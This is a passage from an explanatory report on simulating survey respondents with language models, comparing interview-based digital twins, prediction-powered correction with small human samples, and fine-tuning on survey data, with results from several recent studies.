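Differences in measurement explain part of the conflict between the three studies. Peng and colleagues point out that Park's original correlations compared answers across questions within each person. The latest version of Park's study also reports correlations across people, which for the interview-based simulation were 0.57 on survey questions with ordered answers and 0.65 on yes/no questions. Like the correlations Argyle and colleagues used for votes, these are estimated for the leanings behind people's answers, and they tend to be higher than ordinary correlations. But the difference from the twins' 0.20 is too large for the type of correlation to explain.

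The difference in baselines also explains little of the conflict. The baseline for the twins was a prompt with 14 demographic facts, including religion and income, whereas the baseline for the interviews had only five. But the interviews also improved accuracy by 10 points over the constant guess, while the twins were barely more accurate than a model given no information about the person.

The length of the interviews probably doesn't explain why they help. Giving the model a random fifth of each two-hour transcript preserved most of the gain, while two and a half hours of questionnaires improved the twins only a little. In the dilemma study, longer transcripts contained relevant evidence for more of the questions, but people who had written more were no easier to predict.

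The small sample matters more for the dilemmas. With 46 people, the 95% interval for the effect of the ten main answers ran from −3.0 to +3.5 percentage points. The sample was large enough to detect a gain of 9 or 10 points like the one on the General Social Survey. But on social and moral attitudes, the subject closest to the dilemmas, two-hour interviews improved on demographics by only about 4 points. That is just above the interval, so the two results are nearly compatible, and interviews may help a little with dilemmas.

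Outside researchers cannot yet use the two-hour interviews to settle the question, because the transcripts are private. Academics can get the participants' survey answers on request. Three members of the team, including Park, have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, but they designed the study and collected the data before that.

### How close the questions are to the evidence

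How closely the evidence matches the subject of the questions explains the results best. In the simulations by Park and colleagues, a person's other survey answers helped as much as the interview did, so conversation is not essential. Those answers came from the same survey as the questions to be predicted, and they often dealt with related subjects. The twins also had hundreds of survey answers, but these were mostly about personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, while the new studies asked about things like luxury goods and streaming services. Pew's digital twins estimated public opinion poorly even with earlier answers from the same panel, so having such answers is not always enough.

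The economic games provide the clearest evidence that the interviews improved predictions only where people had talked about the subject, because the participants, transcripts and model were the same as for the survey. The comparison is imperfect because people are also less consistent in the games. They made the same choice two weeks later only 53% of the time, compared with 80% for survey answers, which leaves less to predict.

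To simulate a person's decisions, Su and colleagues suggest asking what the person did in past situations with a similar conflict, instead of what they value. Their fixed follow-up questions, including one about a rule the person had broken, were a step in that direction but did not help. The questions may have to be much closer to the decision, which would make the interview less useful as a general description of the person. Park and colleagues accept a similar limit. They paid participants $60 for the interview and the first round of tests, and note that an interview about fashion would not be worth the cost if the simulation were used to answer questions about exercise.

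## Correcting simulated answers with a small human sample

Researchers who have collected answers from a small sample of people can put those answers in a prompt, fine-tune the model on them, or use them to correct the model's results. Correction can produce an accurate average even when the simulation is very inaccurate, but most of the accuracy comes from the human answers.

### The correction formula

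Suppose a model simulates 10,000 members of a population, and a researcher interviews another 100 people chosen at random from the same population. The model predicts the answers of those 100 people too, so the researcher can measure its average error and remove it:

corrected estimate = average simulated answer + average of (human answer − simulated answer) among the people interviewed.

If the model predicts that 68% of the 100 people in the human sample will say yes, but only 55% do, its prediction is 13 points too high. If 70% of the simulated respondents say yes, the corrected estimate is 70 − 13 = 57%.

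The same calculation can start from the human answers: 55 + (70 − 68) = 57. The model predicts slightly fewer yes answers among the people interviewed than in the population, so the correction raises their average by two points. If the model had predicted 90% and 88% instead, the result would still be 57%. Its overall bias cancels out because the model affects the estimate only through the difference it predicts between the sample and the population.

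Machine-learning researchers have called this method prediction-powered inference since 2023. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that, when estimating an average, the method is identical to a formula survey statisticians published in 1976.

### When it beats the human answers alone

The plain average of the 100 human answers, 55%, is also unbiased and needs no model. The correction is therefore worth making only if it reduces the random error. With n people interviewed and N simulated respondents, the variance of the corrected estimate is

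Var(simulated) / N + Var(human − simulated) / n,

compared with Var(human) / n for the plain average. When N is very large, the first term almost disappears. The correction then helps if the differences between human and simulated answers vary less than the human answers do.

In the example, the plain average has a standard error of 5.0 percentage points. The table shows the standard error of the corrected estimate, which depends on how many of the 100 people the model predicts correctly.

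| Correct predictions | Standard error after correction |
|---|---|
| 85 | 3.6 points |
| 75 | 4.8 points |
| 65 | 5.8 points |
| 52 (what chance would give) | 6.8 points |

The correction helps only if the model is right about more than roughly 74% of people, because below that level the correction adds more noise than it removes.

A tuned version of the formula avoids most of this damage by multiplying the simulated answers by a weight λ. The estimate becomes 55 + λ × (70 − 68), and the researcher chooses the λ that gives the lowest variance in the human sample. If the simulated answers are unrelated to people's answers, λ is close to 0 and the estimate stays near the plain average.

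With a well-chosen λ, the gain in precision depends on the R² of the predictions. The corrected estimate is as precise as a plain average from a sample 1 / (1 − R²) times as large. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, calculate that an R² of 0.10 is equivalent to having 11% more respondents, and an R² of 0.40 to having 67% more. Peng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20 for their digital twins, which is an R² of 0.04. With predictions of that quality, a sample of 100 people would be about as precise as a sample of 104 without them.

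### Three questions and 100 people

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested correction on one diet question and two opinion questions. The diet question came from a US health survey in which about 8,500 people listed everything they had eaten in a day. The aim was to estimate their average energy intake, which was 1,766 kilocalories. The opinion questions came from Pew's panel. One asked people to compare their standard of living with their parents' at the same age, and the other asked how well Supreme Court justices keep their political views out of major decisions.

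Four small models generated the answers. Some prompts gave only demographic facts, while others added a persona that a model had written from the person's earlier answers. The team also fine-tuned models on earlier rounds of the same survey or on a separate collection of Pew results. It then corrected each simulation with 100 human answers and the tuned formula. The table shows errors as percentages of the true average and averages them over the three questions. The last column gives the range of gains in precision, expressed as additional human respondents.

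| Source of the simulated answers | Error before correction | Error after correction | Gain in precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 55.6% | 4.3% | 2.6–6.1% |
| Demographics and persona | 50.8% | 5.4% | 1.0–14.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the same survey | 34.7% | 2.8% | 1.0–2.8% |
| Fine-tuning on other Pew results | 86.2% | 3.5% | 1.3–1.9% |

The claim that about 100 answers bring the error within 5% is therefore true on average for three of the four methods. But the last column shows that nearly all of the improvement over the raw simulations comes from the human answers. Even the largest gain, 14%, makes the standard error only 6% smaller than that of the 100 human answers alone. If the corrected estimate is typically off by 4%, the average of the human answers alone would be off by about 4.3%.

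The tuned formula also gave the simulated answers little weight, with an average λ of 0.15 for diet, 0.30 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. With λ fixed at 1, as in the simple formula, the corrected estimates were on average less precise than the plain average of the human answers. The loss of precision was equivalent to discarding a third or more of the human sample.

Krsteski and colleagues repeated the test with a question from Twin-2K-500 about how much money people would want to take part in a dangerous vaccine trial. Correction reduced errors from 60–95% to 7–10%, but improved precision by less than 2%. Demographic facts probably do little to predict how someone would answer such a question.

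According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), the number of people a researcher needs depends on factors including how much their answers vary, how many of those invited respond and which subgroup the researcher wants to study.

### Ordinary predictors do better

A correction can use predictions from any source, so language models should be compared with conventional predictors. Wei and Zhu did this on 37 questions, mostly about opinions, from the 2022 General Social Survey and 46 from a large national health survey. They predicted answers from facts such as age, education, occupation and income, which the Census Bureau's American Community Survey records for more than three million people. The table gives the average gain in precision for estimates of the population average.

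| | Health | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional predictor trained on earlier years | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| Conventional predictor trained on the same year | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| Best language model | 2.6% | 2.8% |

The General Social Survey had 3,544 participants that year, so a gain of 2.8% is equivalent to about 100 more interviews and a gain of 7.5% to about 270. This is useful when interviews are expensive and predictions cost almost nothing. For a few outcomes, such as how people rate their own health, the gain reached roughly a third. Gains were usually smaller for regression coefficients.

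Language models compare better with conventional predictors on new questions, for which no earlier answers exist. For self-rated health, GPT-5-mini's predictions correlated at 0.44 with people's answers. A conventional predictor reached 0.33 after training on 100 people's answers and 0.46 after training on 1,000. A team with only a few hundred answers to a new question might therefore get better predictions from the language model.

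Gligorić, a member of Krsteski's team, suggests also using the predictions to choose whom to interview. Researchers could interview more of the people whose answers the model is least confident in predicting, rather than choosing people at random, and adjust the correction for the uneven selection. Krsteski and colleagues think this might produce larger gains, but they did not test it.

### How to divide a fixed budget

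Researchers can also train the model on human answers, but they cannot safely use the same answers to correct its estimates. If the model in the first example had memorised the answers of the 100 people, it would predict 55% for them, the measured error would be zero, and the estimate for the population would remain at the uncorrected 70%.

Krsteski and colleagues therefore divided 1,000 human answers about diet between fine-tuning and correction in different proportions. The error was lowest when they used 20% for fine-tuning and 80% for correction. It averaged 1.2% when they used up to 20% for fine-tuning, 1.9% at 40%, and 3.0% at 60% or more. They recommend reserving most of the human answers for correction, but caution that the best split will vary with the survey.

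For a single average, though, even the best division looks like a poor use of the money. Using 200 answers for fine-tuning leaves 800 for correction. To match a plain average of all 1,000 answers, the model would have to make those 800 as informative as 1,000, a gain of 25%. The average gains in this test were between 0.3% and 1.2%. Fine-tuning makes more sense if the training answers already exist, perhaps from an earlier survey, or if the researcher also wants to ask the simulated people other questions. For asking other questions, Krsteski and colleagues recommend using all the answers for fine-tuning.

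### Prompting, correction and fine-tuning on one survey

An accurate average may be of little use to someone who wants to know which people hold a belief. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the methods more broadly in *Beyond the Mean*, using a May 2020 survey in which 1,466 South Koreans rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims about COVID-19. The researchers used the answers of 74 participants to improve the simulations, then tested the simulations on the other 1,392.

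The prompts described each person's demographics, thinking style, sources of information and feelings about the pandemic. Some prompts also included five of the 74 participants as examples. The team also fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-8B on the 74 participants. One wrote its answer as text, and the other chose an option through a small classifier added to the model.

The main outcome was discernment, the difference between a person's average ratings of true and false claims. For relations, the table compares the correlations between discernment and 12 traits in the simulated and human data, on a scale where 1 means the correlations are identical. A smaller distance between the simulated and human distributions of discernment is better. The last column gives the correlation between people's real and simulated discernment.

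| | Relations | Distance between distributions | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, all claims at once | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Prompt, one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Five examples, all claims at once | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Five examples, one claim at a time | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuned, answers as text | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuned, classifier | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.37 |

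The classifier version had the best score in every column, but its advantage is clear only for the distributions. On relations and individuals, its uncertainty intervals overlap with those for prompting one claim at a time, which used no data from the 74 people. Each result comes from one training run and one sample of 74 people. The best correlation, 0.37, means the simulation explained only about 14% of the variance in discernment between individuals.

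Correction is absent from the table because it produces one average per question and no simulated people. When Choi and colleagues applied it to the four prompting methods, the average ratings of false claims went from between 1.77 and 2.06 to 2.11 or 2.12 for all four. The participants' average was 2.04. The corrected estimates all depended mainly on the same 74 people, who had apparently found the false claims slightly more believable than the other participants did. Correction greatly improved the worst simulation and made the best ones a little worse, but nobody could have known which simulations needed it without the full survey.

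Correcting the fine-tuned models with answers from the same people they were trained on had almost no effect, as expected from the memorisation example. For the version that wrote its answers as text, the average score for false claims was 1.57 before correction and 1.58 after.

The classifier version may also have learned less about conservatives, since a random sample of 74 people would include only about 11 of them. Among the 215 conservatives in the test, its score for relations was 0.40, compared with 0.85 overall, and its correlation with individuals was 0.17. The interval around the 0.40 runs from 0 to 0.65, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

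### Training on interviews and survey records

Much larger training sets produce larger gains. For *AlignSurvey*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in two stages. The first stage used about 44,000 interview dialogues from video platforms and books, and about 411,000 records from American, European and Chinese surveys. The second used examples of the test tasks, including answers to the team's own questionnaire, a Chinese household survey and the General Social Survey. The table shows how often the models' answers matched people's.

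| | Team's questionnaire | Chinese household survey | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.6% | 53.4% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4o with three examples | 47.9% | 54.3% | 33.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 16.4% | 52.0% | 25.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), fine-tuned | 55.5% | 67.2% | 51.5% |

The distributions improved even more. On the General Social Survey, the Wasserstein distance was 0.18 for the fine-tuned Qwen model and 1.11 for GPT-4o. The fine-tuned model also did better on a score that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones, so it was not simply choosing the most popular option. Accuracy in predicting people's attitudes rose most for groups such as rural residents, people over 75 and the self-employed.

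Almost all of the gain on the team's questionnaire came from the second stage, the task-specific training. Removing it lowered the fine-tuned models' accuracy from about 55% to about 35%, while removing the interviews and general survey records lowered it by only one or two percentage points. The comparison with GPT-4o is uneven because the fine-tuned models had learned from answers to the same surveys. A conventional predictor trained on those answers would have been a better comparison.

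Fine-tuning did not always beat examples in the prompt either. When Lin and colleagues had the models predict whether people's attitudes were positive, neutral or negative, three examples brought the small models' group distributions about as close to the human ones as fine-tuning did. The fine-tuned models predicted individuals' attitudes better, getting 55 to 57% correct compared with 40 to 45%.

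Some of what a model learns from surveys on one subject carries over to others. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) fine-tuned a model on one Pew survey topic at a time, then tested it on the others. The model's answer distributions moved closer to people's in every combination of topics except one. Brand and colleagues found no such benefit for new product categories, perhaps because opinions on different public issues have more in common than demand for different products.

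### Disagreement after fine-tuning

Ziaei and Zhang's team each found that fine-tuning on the World Values Survey made models more accurate but less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* suggests that this loss of variety is avoidable. It measures how often two answers to the same prompt are identical. If people split 60 to 40 between two answers, two random people agree 52% of the time. Two answers from a model that splits 99 to 1 agree 98% of the time, or 1.9 times as often.

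Before fine-tuning, three of the four small models gave answers that were too repetitive, with typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. After enough training on answers from the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey, all four had typical ratios close to 1. A model trained on too little data can produce too much variety or too little.

A typical ratio can still hide large differences between questions. The answers of Ziaei's most accurate fine-tuned model had 97% of the human spread on one question, but on another the model gave every simulated respondent the same answer. GPT-4o, which Ziaei had not fine-tuned, did the same on that second question, so fine-tuning may have failed to restore the disagreement rather than removed it.

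### The simulated people stay the same

Unlike retrieval and fine-tuning, correction changes the estimate without changing any simulated person's answer. In the first example, about 1,300 of the 10,000 simulated respondents would have to switch from yes to no to remove the model's 13-point error, but the formula doesn't identify which ones. A researcher who asked the simulated yes-voters to explain their answers would therefore still be questioning some who should have answered no.

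Simulations corrected to give an accurate average can still be far off for individuals. In their diet simulations, Krsteski and colleagues got the average energy intake right to within a few percent, but the best model's predictions for individuals were off by 815 kilocalories on average, almost half of the average intake. Personas based on the person's earlier answers had produced the largest gain in precision, but their predictions for individuals were off by 1,418 kilocalories on average, compared with 1,257 for personas based on demographics alone.

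Applying the same correction to everyone can also make the estimate for a group worse. If a model is 10 points too high for men and correct for women, the overall error is 5 points, and subtracting it from everyone leaves the estimate 5 points too high for men and 5 points too low for women. When Krsteski and colleagues shifted a fine-tuned model's answers to match the corrected average, the error fell from 13.9% to 8.7% for men but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. The error also fell in the five other groups they checked. A researcher can correct each group separately, but needs human answers from each one. Ten people from a small group would give a standard error of about 16 points on a question that divides the group evenly.

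The correction also assumes that the people interviewed represent the population. If people who distrust institutions refuse to take part, the corrected estimate will be wrong in the same way as the plain average.

Learning a separate correction for each person's answers is possible, but the results so far are modest. Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, trained a small neural network to predict people's answers from the question, the person's profile and the answers of eight language models playing that person. On OpinionQA, it chose the right option 46.4% of the time, compared with 43.3% for GPT-4o's uncorrected answers. The same kind of network reached 44.6% without any language model's answers as input. Adding the simulated answers helped more in predicting the average answer to a question, reducing the network's error by about a third.
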